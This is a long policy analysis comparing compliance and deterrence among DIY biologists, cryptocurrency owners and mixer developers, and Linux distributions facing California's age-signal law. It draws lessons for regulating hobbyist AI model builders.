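When Covid-19 arrived, DIY biologists had to decide how much authority to accept from their own experts. In February 2020 Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform that three of them had launched in 2019, opened a programme for pandemic projects that attracted thousands of people. Some proposed collecting samples that might have brought the virus into their laboratories. On 11 March Thomas Landrain, JOGL's co-founder and chief executive, suggested a biosafety board. By early April its ten members had published 15 pages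 of guidelines, which ruled out tests on people or animals without prior approval.

The participants disagreed about whether the board should advise or command. One of JOGL's leaders wanted to be able to expel projects that ignored its warnings, but most of the board preferred to advise. Some members doubted that people on an open platform would accept orders, or that the board had any right to give them. Mandatory review would also have needed procedures for approvals, violations and appeals, which nobody had written. If the board approved a project that then hurt someone, its members might be liable, and that risk could have discouraged the professionals they hoped to recruit.

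The board became advisory, and JOGL's management kept the power to remove people. Late in 2020, a group called RaDVaC, which had published instructions for a homemade Covid vaccine, considered joining the platform. By then the board had been inactive for months. JOGL's leaders and two board members spoke to RaDVaC on an informal video call, and the group then stopped taking part. People involved later gave different accounts of whether JOGL had turned RaDVaC away, but two of them thought the written guidelines had made it easier to say no.

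Projects already on the platform seem to have made little use of the guidelines. Researchers interviewed 12 project participants, nine of whom knew the guidelines existed. Eight of those nine had received a small grant from JOGL, which required applicants to tick a box agreeing to follow the guidelines. The three who didn't know about the guidelines had no grant. None of the 12 mentioned using them, and one board member thought that everyone who needed the guidelines already knew what was in them. The sample is small, but requiring grant applicants to agree to the guidelines seems to have made people aware of them more reliably than publishing them did.

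### The case for binding rules

Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher, argues in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) that discussions of regulation tend to ignore how much DIY biology laboratories already regulate themselves. Sundaram questions whether unregulated work is necessarily unsafe and whether official oversight necessarily makes work safer.

Others want firmer rules. Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* argues that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training in safety and ethics, and that national laws are often vague and outdated. Landrain and several colleagues called for a "binding" approach to safety years before he proposed JOGL's board. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan and colleagues suggested requiring all sellers of genetic sequences to register and to check that buyers of risky material have suitable credentials.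 *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* reviews these proposals and concludes that the current framework, which relies on self-regulation, is adequate for now.

Self-regulation may have been easy for DIY biologists because so many of them trained or work in institutional science. Ikemoto argues that they have tacitly conformed to its norms. They may have learned safe habits at university and written them down later. If so, the community laboratories are weak evidence that a hobby can create such habits by itself. Many hobbyist AI builders are self-taught, and even those with computing degrees may never have had to pass safety training before using the equipment.

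### Self-experimenters and kit sellers

Community laboratories' policies often restrict experiments on humans, so people who want to edit their own genes tend to work elsewhere. Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019), in *Regulating genetic biohacking*, concede that the laboratories' rules have only a weak effect on these people. Some DIY biologists also object to asking permission at all. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* recounts that Meredith Patterson, in her 2010 *Biopunk Manifesto*, claimed a right to direct one's own research and dismissed the precautionary principle as paternalism. She also called on "biopunks" to take responsibility for their work.

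The best-known self-experimenter is Josiah Zayner, who has a doctorate in biophysics and founded The Odin, which sells gene-editing kits to hobbyists. At a conference in San Francisco in October 2017, he injected himself with a homemade preparation intended to make his muscles grow. Officials in Germany and the United States tried several ways to restrain self-experimenters and their suppliers, with little visible effect on the most determined.

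In January 2017 Germany's consumer protection office warned that anyone who used a kit to modify organisms outside a licensed laboratory risked a fine of up to €50,000 and possibly prison. The rule was already in place under the country's 1990 Genetic Engineering Act. Eireiner found that most German community laboratories avoid genetic modification, but the warning may not be the reason. Several of the eight Germans Eireiner interviewed between 2020 and 2022 said their projects did not need genetic modification. Some of the largest German groups are interested in mushrooms and sustainable farming.

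The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own warning in November 2017, a few weeks after Zayner's injection. It said that any use of CRISPR, the most popular gene-editing tool, in humans was gene therapy and so subject to regulation, and that selling kits for self-administration was illegal. The FDA's authority can extend to materials that hobbyists give away, according to Zettler and colleagues. Three months after the warning, Aaron Traywick, a biotechnology entrepreneur, injected himself with a homemade herpes treatment in front of an audience in Texas. (Eireiner mistakenly attributes this to Zayner.) By July 2019 the FDA had taken no public enforcement action against any gene-editing hobbyist, and The Odin was still selling kits, which it said were not for use on people.

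Traywick's performance seems to have affected Zayner more than the FDA did. That month Zayner told *The Atlantic* that he regretted his own public injection and feared somebody would eventually get hurt.

In May 2019 California officials investigated Zayner on suspicion of practising medicine without a licence, apparently without bringing charges. That year the state also passed a law, in force since January 2020, requiring sellers of gene-therapy kits to state on their websites and packaging that the kits are not for self-administration. Sellers need only display this warning, and buyers who ignore it don't break this law. Later in 2020 Zayner and two other biohackers tested a homemade Covid vaccine on themselves, so neither the investigation nor his own regrets had deterred him for long.

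Nobody knows how many people read one of these warnings and dropped the idea. People who inject themselves on stage make the news, so press coverage probably exaggerates defiance, much as the Wilson Center survey exaggerates compliance. Still, the warnings did not stop the few people whose behaviour had prompted the concern.

Disapproval from other DIY biologists didn't stop them either. Several Canadians told Eireiner that they wanted nothing to do with Zayner's kind of biohacking, and one was comfortable with the regulators because "they recognise we're not Josiah Zayner". Someone with his own company and audience can carry on despite that rejection. Someone who shares AI models and has a large following could similarly carry on after being expelled from a forum.

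Suppliers and platforms are easier to influence. Zettler and colleagues suggest that owners of gene-editing patents could impose conditions on kit makers, and that the threat of lawsuits from injured customers might deter sellers of unsafe kits. The funding website Kickstarter banned genetically modified organisms as rewards in the summer of 2013, after a Californian group raised almost $500,000 there to develop a glowing plant and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The group planned to avoid federal permit rules by making the seeds with a technique the rules didn't cover. The ban prevented later projects from raising money on the site by promising modified organisms to backers.

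### Why British laboratories closed

In Britain, nobody may genetically modify organisms at home. The work has to take place in premises that have notified the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. DIY biology there peaked around 2016 and 2017 and then shrank. MadLab in Manchester closed its biology laboratory, a group in Nottingham apparently stopped, and by 2022 the only community laboratories that had notified the HSE were in London and Cambridge. The rule may not have caused this decline.

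The timing doesn't fit well. Britain had required notification since before the hobby existed, and the current regulations date from 2014, two or three years before the peak. The organisers whom Eireiner interviewed blamed high rents, lack of money, the loss of members and volunteers during the pandemic, and the end of a craze. MadLab's organisers said they had found other opportunities. Comparing Eireiner's three countries doesn't support a simple link with strictness either:

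| Country | Rules and contact with officials | The hobby by 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Permissive; the public health agency organised national meetings in 2016 and 2020 | Many laboratories survived the pandemic, but Montreal's closed its premises |
| Britain | Genetic modification only in notified premises; little contact with the regulator | Several laboratories had closed |
| Germany | Strict; organisers often don't know which official to ask | Active, largely online and in temporary spaces, with little genetic modification |

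The Canadians spoke highly of their regulator, and one thought it had done well because it hadn't added more regulations. Their goodwill is poor evidence that they would obey a burdensome rule, since it is easy to approve of a regulator that imposes nothing new.

The rule may still have held back British laboratories. One organiser told Eireiner that nothing in British policy had been a barrier, and praised the HSE's guidance, but also called the barriers to genetic modification "very, very, very high" because beginners can't start at home as some Americans do. These statements are compatible because the organiser already had a working laboratory, and the second remark was about people who don't. Compliance also takes money and volunteers' time, so it will be harder for a laboratory that has just lost half its members.

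Eireiner interviewed only seven British DIY biologists, recruited through events, community laboratories and referrals, so the sample wouldn't include anyone who read the requirements in 2015 and chose another hobby. The rule probably didn't start the decline, but it may well have kept the number of laboratories small and made the remaining ones more fragile.

### Quitting, and the missing compliance rate

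Compliance figures can mislead when some hobbyists respond to a rule by quitting, which is legal. Suppose 100 people modify bacteria at home and a new law requires them to use a licensed laboratory. Twenty join one, 50 give up the hobby and 30 carry on at home. The compliance rate is 40% among people still modifying bacteria but 70% among the original 100, because the second figure includes those who quit. A regulator worried about accidents might be pleased with the 70%, but one who wanted the hobby to be both safe and active would have failed.

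People can also give up only part of a hobby, as Germans do if they keep their biology groups but avoid genetic modification. Others may carry on in secret. Grushkin and colleagues report the argument that stricter oversight would drive DIY biologists underground and so multiply the risks. One German organiser told Eireiner that much activity happens at home because equipping a laboratory to the legal standard costs so much. But home projects such as growing mushrooms in a basement may be legal, so this doesn't show that illegal experiments moved into homes. The people who leave are also likely to be the cautious ones with careers to protect, in which case those who remain will look more defiant even if nobody's attitude has changed.

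No reliable compliance rate exists for DIY biologists, because there is no complete list of them to sample randomly and the HSE mostly relies on academics and other outsiders to find out what they are doing. The evidence supports a rough ranking. Compliance is probably highest in shared laboratories that inspect projects before they start. It is less certain among people who work partly at home, and lowest among committed self-experimenters, who have carried on despite official warnings. Zettler and colleagues think regulators should accept some violations, because pursuing perfect compliance would use up scarce staff and hold back useful work.

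Quitting is also more likely when carrying on is difficult. British DIY biologists told Eireiner that their community laboratories could order materials that suppliers wouldn't normally send to a home address. If such a laboratory closes, a member who does nothing has in effect quit. A hobbyist AI builder already has the computer and the downloaded model at home, so she can carry on without doing anything about a new rule.

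## Cryptocurrency users, tax reporting and the prosecution of developers

Someone who owns cryptocurrency and ignores the tax rules is much like a hobbyist who ignores a rule on AI models, because both avoid the effort of complying. Economists have been able to count how many cryptocurrency owners disobey because tax agencies in Norway and Denmark obtained customers' trading records. Nobody has managed such a count for drone pilots or do-it-yourself biologists.

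Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital assets whose transactions are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It shows which account paid which, but not who owns the accounts. Most people, however, buy and sell through exchanges, companies that often know their customers' names. The state can therefore require exchanges to report on their customers, which economists call third-party reporting. It could similarly require model repositories to report on people who upload models.

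### Undeclared holdings in Norway

Norwegians must declare any cryptocurrency they own on 31 December and any gains or losses from selling it during the year, even if they owe no tax. Since 2019 the Norwegian Tax Administration has demanded complete trading records from the domestic exchanges, which check their customers' identity documents. The agency knows much less about Norwegians' trading on foreign exchanges.

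Meling, Mogstad and Vestre (2024), in *Crypto Tax Evasion*, combined these trading records with everyone's tax returns and a national survey. The survey put the share of Norwegians aged 15 and over who owned cryptocurrency at 6.9%, or about 308,000 people. Only 36,549 people declared any for 2021, so roughly 88% of owners had failed to. The trading records let the researchers divide owners by where they traded. The numbers in the second row here follow from the other two:

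| Norwegian owners, 2021 | People | Declared | Did not declare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held cryptocurrency from domestic exchanges | 80,888 | 16,507 | 80% |
| Held it only from elsewhere | about 227,400 | about 20,000 | 91% |
| All owners | about 308,300 | 36,549 | 88% |

The 88% estimate depends on a survey of 1,020 people, about 70 of whom said they owned cryptocurrency. Sampling error alone would allow a figure from about 85% to 90%. The interviews also took place around the start of March 2021, ten months before owners had to value their holdings. The next survey, a year later, found that 9.8% of Norwegians owned cryptocurrency, which would raise the share who didn't declare to about 92%.

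The 80% figure is firmer because it comes from matching named customers to their own tax returns. It's also more surprising, because these customers had shown identification to a company that passed their trades to the tax office, and four in five still declared nothing.

More than three-quarters of cryptocurrency owners failed to declare in every group the researchers examined: men and women, young and old, and people in Oslo and elsewhere. Distrust of the state among young male programmers therefore can't explain the pattern.

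### What Norwegians stood to lose

Most of these people owed little tax. Those who traded on domestic exchanges and declared nothing owed an average of $200 on that trading for 2021, while people who did declare owed an average of $1,035. From these figures, Meling and his co-authors estimate that the average non-declarer owed between $200 and $1,087, after allowing for some under-reporting by those who declared. For the lower limit, they assume that non-declarers who traded only elsewhere owed more than those who used domestic exchanges, as was the case among people who declared. For 2020 the range was $74 to $543.

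Many cryptocurrency holders in Norway owed no tax. Norway taxes gains at 22%, but only when the owner sells, and its wealth tax applied only to single people with more than about $150,000. A student who bought $500 of bitcoin and kept it would break the reporting rule by leaving it off her return, but she would probably face no penalty.

Those who owed tax and didn't declare it had to pay the tax plus a 20% surcharge if they were caught. In Becker's terms, someone who owes $200 saves $200 by keeping quiet and pays $240 if the tax office catches her. Declaring is cheaper on average only if she thinks the chance of getting caught is above 200/240, or 83%. The threshold is the same for any sum, because the surcharge is proportional to the tax. A person who cared only about money might therefore keep quiet even at a high risk of detection, so the low rate of declaration doesn't show that Norwegians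 were indifferent to that risk.

### Why other estimates are 17% and 40%

Barake, Økland and Le Pouhaër estimated in *Who Owns Cryptocurrency?* that 17% of Norwegian owners complied in 2021, compared with the 12% that figures from Meling's team imply. The two teams found that nearly the same share of people declared cryptocurrency, 0.85% of adults in one study and 0.81% of people aged 15 and over in the other. Barake's team arrived at a higher compliance rate because it estimated that fewer people owned cryptocurrency, close to 5% of adults.

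The 40% figure comes from the bankruptcy of Celsius, an American company that paid interest on cryptocurrency deposits. Celsius collapsed in 2022 and had to publish its customers' names and balances, and Barake's team matched the Norwegian names to tax returns. Barake presents the result in IFC Review as the rate for Norwegian owners generally, but Celsius customers were probably unusual. Someone who lends coins to a foreign company for interest is likely to have more money in cryptocurrency, and to know the rules better, than someone who bought a little out of curiosity. That would explain why 40% of them declared their cryptocurrency when the same team estimated 17% for all owners.

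Among the Celsius customers, 55% of those in their thirties declared, compared with 28% of those under 30 and 20% of those over 60. The rate rose with income, from 28% in the bottom half to 64% in the top 1%, but not with wealth.

### Reminder letters and imaginary audits

In November 2020 the Norwegian Tax Administration wrote to all 1,401 people who had declared cryptocurrency for 2018 but not for 2019. The letter reminded them that cryptocurrency was taxable, explained how to declare it and mentioned that the agency had access to transaction data, without saying which data.

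Meling's team found that 44.9% of the recipients declared some cryptocurrency in their next return, compared with 19.5% of about 6,600 customers of domestic exchanges who had also declared none for 2019 but received no letter. The recipients paid $146 more tax on average than this comparison group, or $122 more after adjustment for differences such as age and income. Each letter cost about $30.

An increase of 25 percentage points is large for a single letter, but the agency had not chosen the recipients at random. They had all declared before, so they knew how, and they may have been more willing than most. Some recipients may also have sold everything and had nothing left to declare. The letter combined a reminder with a hint of surveillance, so the result can't show whether recipients responded because they had forgotten the rule or because they were afraid. A regulator could copy the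 idea without knowing which. A repository could send a similar message to every user who published a model without the required information.

The researchers also calculated what the agency would gain by demanding documents from taxpayers, at a cost of $180 per case. These are projections, because no such audits of cryptocurrency owners had taken place. Auditing known non-declarers would raise more than it cost, since even the lowest estimate of what they owed was $200. Auditing Norwegians at random would lose money, since it would raise at most $65 each. If the agency didn't know who owned cryptocurrency, it would do best to choose whom to audit by age and income. On the central estimate, it should audit people under 44 whose incomes were in roughly the top fifth. On the lowest estimate, it should audit only people under 30 in the top 2% of incomes, and would gain just $20,000 in total.

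An AI regulator would have a similar problem. Even if it could identify a hobbyist who broke a rule, the harm one person did might not justify the cost of pursuing her.

### Denmark's surprise demand for records

Denmark provides something close to an experiment on the certainty of detection. On 14 January 2019, its tax agency ordered all three Danish exchanges, without warning, to hand over their customers' transactions for the previous three years. Customers couldn't undo their trades, but they still had time to declare their 2018 earnings. In May 2022, the agency demanded another three years of records.

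Boas and Barake (2024), in *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies*, matched the records to tax returns. They classed as non-compliant only sellers who reported neither a gain nor a loss, so a seller who reported just part of a gain counted as compliant. Even by this lenient test, more than 90% of sellers were non-compliant in every year from 2017 to 2021.

Measured by the value of sales rather than the number of sellers, non-compliance was 80% to 90% until 2019 and fell to 69% in 2021. Nearly all of the improvement came from the tenth of sellers with the largest sales, whose non-compliant share fell to 55%. Among other sellers it stayed at around 90%. In 2017 the largest sellers sold an average of 193,000 kroner each (about $30,000), and the others 15,500 kroner (about $2,400).

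To estimate how much of the change the order caused, Boas and Barake compared 9,903 customers of the Danish exchanges with 8,088 people who had used only foreign ones. They identified the second group from bank transfers. The two groups' reported gains had followed similar trends before the order. By 2020, the Danish exchanges' customers reported more than the comparison group, by an amount equal to 104% of their own reported gains in 2017.

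That sounds enormous, but it started from a low base. These customers had reported 10.2 million kroner in 2017, so the order brought in about 10.6 million more. Boas and Barake estimate what share of their true gains this was:

1. Reported gains in the comparison group fell by 56.1% between 2017 and 2020. Without the order, the Danish exchanges' customers would have reported 10.2 × (1 − 0.561) = 4.48 million kroner.
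2. In 2017 they had reported 11.2% of their gains. If that rate had stayed the same, their true gains in 2020 were 4.48 / 0.112 = 40 million kroner.
3. The extra 10.6 million is therefore 26.5% of their true gains.

The second step is the weakest, because nobody observed what these people earned on foreign exchanges in 2020. If they would have reported 15% of their gains without the order, the extra reporting would come to about 35% of the total. Either way, the order substantially increased the amount reported but had very little effect on how many people obeyed.

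### Why nine in ten still reported nothing

Some investors moved their trading out of sight, to foreign exchanges. Boas and Barake compared 835 people who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before the order with 8,733 who had used only foreign ones. Within two quarters, the first group's transfers to or from foreign exchanges had risen noticeably relative to the second's. The increase equalled about a third of the first group's earlier activity on Danish exchanges. These people already had foreign accounts, though, so moving was easy for them. If nobody else moved, the shift was only 3.7% of all trading on the Danish exchanges before the order.

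The increase was relative, because the cryptocurrency boom of 2017 had ended and both groups used foreign exchanges less after the order than in the last quarter of 2018. On average, use fell by about 71% in the comparison group and 26% among people who had also used Danish exchanges. Transfers are also only a proxy for trading, since people can move coins between exchanges without involving a bank.

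Displacement can't explain the 90%. That figure covers people who sold on Danish exchanges, where the tax agency could see the sales. If the people most intent on evading tax had left those exchanges, the remaining sellers should have looked more honest.

The small sums at stake explain more. Only the largest sellers changed their behaviour, as one would expect if people declared when the sums were large enough to worry about. But large sellers may also have thought an audit more likely, or have employed accountants, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of the sums.

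Ignorance and inconvenience probably mattered as well. Danish tax returns had no line for cryptocurrency, so owners had to know to enter gains under "Other personal income". They also had to match each sale to their oldest remaining purchase. Someone who bought one coin for $100 and another for $300, then sold one for $400, had a gain of $300 because the $100 coin counted as the one sold. Doing this for a few dozen trades on two exchanges is tedious and takes an evening.

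Danes could deduct up to 26% of their cryptocurrency losses from their tax bill, so people who had lost money had a reason to report it. Yet Boas and Barake found similarly high non-compliance when they analysed losses separately. A few people may have kept quiet about losses to avoid drawing attention to other holdings. Most people probably didn't know they could claim losses, or found it too much trouble.

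Norwegian officials also suspect that many owners made an honest mistake. Norwegian tax returns arrive with wages and bank balances already filled in, and many people may not realise that cryptocurrency is missing, according to Life in Norway's *Norway Tax Authority Believes Norwegians Are Hiding Money In Cryptocurrency*. In Equitable Growth's *Addressing pervasive tax evasion by cryptocurrency users*, Meling's team suggests that people who traded outside the domestic exchanges may have understood their tax duties less well, or felt safer because nobody reported on them.

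The order may also have barely changed how likely investors thought they were to face a penalty, which neither study asked them about. The Danish response in tax returns grew gradually and became statistically clear only in 2020, which Boas and Barake think could reflect news of the order spreading. The news was hard to miss in Norway, where the agency announced every tax season how many owners it had found in its data, and the main exchanges emailed customers about the rules and offered free tax tools. The 80% who still declared nothing may have known about the data and concluded, after a year or two without a letter, that nobody would act on it.

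The evidence fits a combination of small sums, ignorance and a weak expectation of punishment better than mass flight abroad, but it doesn't show how much each of the three contributed.

This is consistent with the principle that certainty deters, because Nagin's version concerns the certainty of apprehension, and the agency can hold a person's records without catching them. The order greatly increased the agency's ability to catch people, but the agency still had to match the records, choose whom to audit and send a bill. The early records often lacked taxpayer numbers, so officials had to match customers by name and similar details. Compliance rose among the largest sellers, who had the most reason to expect an audit.

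The result counts against the common hope that reporting duties will make people obey once they know the state can see them. Reporting by employers and banks works so well partly because the tax agency uses it to fill in the return, leaving an honest taxpayer nothing to do. The agency received the cryptocurrency records, but owners still had to fill in the form themselves, much as drone pilots had to buy and attach a module. Even if a repository had to tell a regulator who uploaded each model, hobbyists might still ignore a separate duty to register.

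### The rise in Norwegian declarations

More Norwegians have since begun to declare their cryptocurrency. Only 6,470 did so in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *Norway sees surge in cryptocurrency tax declarations*. More than 73,000 did so for 2024, up about 30% on the year before, according to official figures in the law firm Melo's *Increase in the number of taxpayers reporting crypto assets* (2025). In Sweden, the number of people who declared cryptocurrency sales rose from around 100 to over 8,000 in eight years, according to the Swedish Tax Agency's *An Assessment of the Tax Gap from Cryptocurrency Trading* (2024).

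In the years before the 2024 figures, the Norwegian agency collected the exchanges' records, sent the letters, publicised its findings, added a line for cryptocurrency to the return and carried out audits that uncovered large undeclared sums. It also lets people correct their returns for up to three years, and those who do so before an audit begins may avoid the surcharge. The director general of taxation, Nina Schanke Funnemark, credits these measures for the rise in declarations. They overlapped, so nobody can tell which of them worked. Rising prices would have increased declarations anyway by attracting new owners and giving existing ones more to declare.

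The compliance rate has risen much less than the number of declarations. If Norway had as many cryptocurrency owners in 2024 as in early 2022, about 448,000, 73,000 declarations would mean that 16% complied. Boas and Barake note that the latest version of the Norwegian study, from 2026, finds that non-compliance remained high through 2024.

Governments are tightening reporting rules. From 2026, Norwegian exchanges and custodians have a permanent duty to report to the tax agency, which previously made only occasional demands. More than 75 countries have committed to exchanging information on each other's cryptocurrency investors from 2027, which should make it harder to hide holdings on foreign exchanges. People can still trade directly with one another without going through a company, as they did in about a fifth of transactions in a Danish survey from 2021.

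### Tornado Cash and the people who wrote it

Hobbyist AI builders are more like the programmers who write cryptocurrency software and give it away than the investors who only use it. A few of these programmers have received prison sentences for writing and releasing it.

Their projects were mixers, which give users some privacy on a public blockchain. A mixer pools many people's coins and lets each person withdraw the same amount to a new account, so observers can't easily tell whose coins went where. This helps people who don't want an employer to see their savings, but it also helps thieves hide where stolen coins went. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, ran as a set of programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change the core programs, and after that nobody could turn them off.

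On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash under sanctions, accusing it of helping criminals, including North Korean hackers, launder more than $7 billion. Using it became illegal for Americans. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because software that nobody controls isn't anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The criminal cases against developers and operators went ahead separately:

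| Defendant | Project | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexey Pertsev | Tornado Cash | Dutch court, May 2024: five years and four months for money laundering |
| Roman Storm | Tornado Cash | New York jury, August 2025: guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business; no verdict on money laundering or sanctions charges |
| Keonne Rodriguez | Samourai Wallet | Pleaded guilty; five years in November 2025 |
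| William Hill | Samourai Wallet | Pleaded guilty; four years in November 2025 |
| Roman Sterlingov | Bitcoin Fog | Twelve and a half years in November 2024 |

Sterlingov's case is the least relevant to hobbyists, because Bitcoin Fog took custody of its customers' coins like an ordinary business. It is also the most settled, because an appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence against him reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet, by contrast, left users in control of their own coins, and many programmers had believed that the licensing rules for money transmitters therefore didn't cover such software.

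### How users and other developers reacted

The sanctions sharply reduced use of Tornado Cash at first. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that the money flowing into it fell by 68% over the next 30 days. The Tornado Cash website disappeared, but the programs on the blockchain kept running, and people with enough skill could reach them without the website. For some months, companies that helped assemble most new Ethereum blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions, which delayed the transactions but didn't stop them.

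Ordinary users had more reason to leave Tornado Cash than criminals did. According to the analysis firm Elliptic, North Korean hackers switched to another mixer, Sinbad, then returned to Tornado Cash after the authorities seized Sinbad in November 2023. The departure of legitimate users also made Tornado Cash less effective, because a mixer hides each user's transactions among those of other users.

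Some people openly defied the sanctions. Soon after they began, somebody used Tornado Cash to send small sums to the public accounts of celebrities, who could not refuse them and so technically received money from a banned source. After GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed the project's files, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy for teaching and research. In September 2022 the Treasury clarified that Americans could lawfully publish and discuss the code, and GitHub then restored the files.

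No count of developers isolates the effect of the arrests, because the sanctions came during a collapse in cryptocurrency prices, which drove programmers away from all kinds of projects. The remaining evidence is individual decisions, several of which came within weeks of the Samourai developers' arrest in April 2024. The French company behind Phoenix, a bitcoin wallet that isn't a mixer, withdrew it from American app stores and brought it back about a year later. The company that coordinated mixing for Wasabi, a rival of Samourai, shut that service down in June 2024.

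Samourai's mixing service depended on a central server, so unlike Tornado Cash, it stopped as soon as the authorities seized the server. But its code was public, and other programmers, working anonymously, adapted it into a wallet called Ashigaru and started their own mixing service in 2025.

The prosecutions appear to have deterred developers who had companies, real names and American customers, including at least one whose product differed from the defendants'. They did not deter people willing to work anonymously. This evidence comes from a handful of cases and omits developers who abandoned an idea before announcing it, so the deterrent effect could be considerably larger.

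It's also unclear whether the length of the prison sentences deterred developers. Phoenix left the American app stores more than a year before anyone from Samourai was sentenced. Developers learned from the arrests that prosecutors considered this kind of software illegal, which many had doubted. This raised their estimates of both the chance of prosecution and the likely penalty. In April 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop pursuing mixers for what their users did, and Phoenix returned to the American app stores that same month. The perceived chance of prosecution explains this timing better than the severity of the penalty does.

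Samourai's developers collected fees from a service they ran every day, and prosecutors argued that they and Storm knew criminals were using their software. By contrast, a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned AI model for free may never learn who downloads it. She is more like Green, who posted the Tornado Cash code and was not prosecuted. If prosecutors did charge someone like her, the case might affect other hobbyists more than the mixer cases did, because far more of them would see the defendant's situation as similar to their own.

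## Volunteer Linux developers and California's age-signal law

Volunteer Linux developers had more than a year's notice of California's age-signal law, which applied to them, so they could say in advance whether they would obey it. The programmers who wrote cryptocurrency mixers had little warning that prosecutors would treat their software as illegal.

Linux is a free operating system that anyone may copy and change. People install it as a distribution, which combines the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs. Companies maintain some distributions, such as Ubuntu, while small groups of volunteers maintain others in their spare time.

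### An age question at setup

Governor Newsom's office announced California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) and several other child-safety laws in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). The governor signed the act on 13 October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It then tells applications the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or 18 and over) but not the birth date. For devices already in use, the operating system must ask by 1 July 2027.

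The duty is light because nobody checks the stated age against an identity document and parents don't have to approve downloads. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* describes laws in Utah, Texas and Louisiana that do require parental approval.

The penalties are heavier and can reach $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Suppose a distribution has 20,000 users in California, and 1% of them are children with their own computers. Ignoring the law could cost its developers 200 × $2,500, or $500,000. If a court found the violation intentional, the maximum would be $1.5 million, and a public announcement that the developers would never comply would make intent easy to prove.

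Legislators seem to have had large companies in mind. Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025) describes the act as a law for app stores and smartphone systems such as Apple's and Google's. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among its supporters, and the State Assembly passed it 58 to 0, according to Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*. But the act put the duty on any "person or entity" that develops, licenses or controls an operating system. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it had no revenue test in its definition, so a student who maintained a small distribution had the same duty as Apple.

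Apple already has an account for nearly every customer and can add an age question to the sign-up form. A volunteer project usually has no customer accounts, because the username and password someone chooses when installing Linux stay on that computer. People often download the system from servers lent by universities and companies, so the project's developers can't tell how many users they have or how many are Californian children. Anyone may also change the code, so a user who dislikes the age question can remove it and publish the modified version.

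### How eleven projects responded

The Linux news site It's FOSS collected the responses of eleven projects, apparently before legislators had proposed any exemption. The table follows It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding*:

| Response | Projects | What their developers said or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring ways to comply | Ubuntu, Fedora, elementary OS | Ubuntu and Fedora developers discussed keeping the age bracket on the user's own computer; elementary OS expected to rely on Ubuntu's solution |
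| Considering compliance under protest | Pop!_OS | System76, the computer maker behind it, criticised the law but was considering minimal changes |
| Withdrawing from California | MidnightBSD | Changed its licence to bar Californians from desktop use from 1 January 2027 |
| Refusing | Omarchy, Adenix | Said they would not act on the law |
| Waiting for larger projects | NixOS | Discussed what others might do |
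| No public position | Linux Mint, Arch Linux, SUSE | – |

(MidnightBSD belongs to a separate family of free operating systems, but the law affected it in the same way.)

It's FOSS describes the first two groups as planning to comply, which slightly overstates their position. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, was reviewing the law with its lawyers and had announced no changes. The Fedora discussion was about what a harmless design might look like, such as a small file that the installer would fill in.

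Of the seven projects that took a position, three (43%) refused or withdrew. That percentage is a very poor guide to how many Linux users would have had a compliant system, because a few people can start a distribution, declare that it will ignore the law, and count as much as Canonical. Ubuntu and Fedora are among the most popular distributions, while Adenix is obscure even among Linux enthusiasts.

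None of the developers quoted by It's FOSS mentions the fines. Aaron Rainbolt, a member of the Ubuntu Community Council, wanted a design that would comply "while also not being a privacy disaster". System76 worried that applications might restrict people whose computers sent no age signal. MidnightBSD seems to have changed its licence to avoid liability, but its leader said the reason was that age checks were impractical for open-source systems.

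Projects backed by companies were generally more willing to comply. Canonical, System76 and Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, have offices, assets and customers, so they would be easy to sue. They also have lawyers who can tell them how little the law requires. But the pattern is weak. SUSE, a sizeable German company, said nothing. Omarchy's creator, David Heinemeier Hansson, co-owns a successful American software firm and could afford legal advice, yet he dismissed the law with an insult and said he had no plans to respond to it.

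Hansson's reaction is easier to understand if he thought California would never enforce the law against a free operating system. The Linux site It's FOSS described enforcement against community projects as unclear, and a penalty of $7,500 per child does not deter anyone who believes there is no chance of a lawsuit.

### Who would have taken finished code?

Ubuntu's community came close to offering other projects finished code, which would have tested whether reluctant developers object to a rule or only to the work of following it. Its developers discussed an optional interface based on D-Bus, which Linux programs use to exchange messages on the same computer. Applications could have used it to get the user's age bracket without contacting an outside server, and other distributions could have adopted it with little work.

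The elementary OS developers were ready to take it. NixOS developers were waiting to see what the larger projects did, and It's FOSS guessed that Linux Mint would follow Ubuntu. These projects seem to have lacked time and an agreed design, which in a volunteer project is a form of inability to comply. MidnightBSD probably belongs in the same group, because its leader said the ban on Californians would last only until a better solution appeared.

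MidnightBSD changed its licence to avoid trouble with California, and the change meant it no longer counted as free software under Debian's licence rules. The new licence can't stop a Californian from downloading the system. It mainly shifts the violation from the developers to the user, who now breaks a licence.

Omarchy and Adenix would probably have rejected the code. Adenix's developers said they refused on principle, and Hansson scorned the law itself, not the work involved. The two projects are the best candidates for defiance here, but Sherman's conditions for defiance after a sanction don't apply because nobody had yet punished them.

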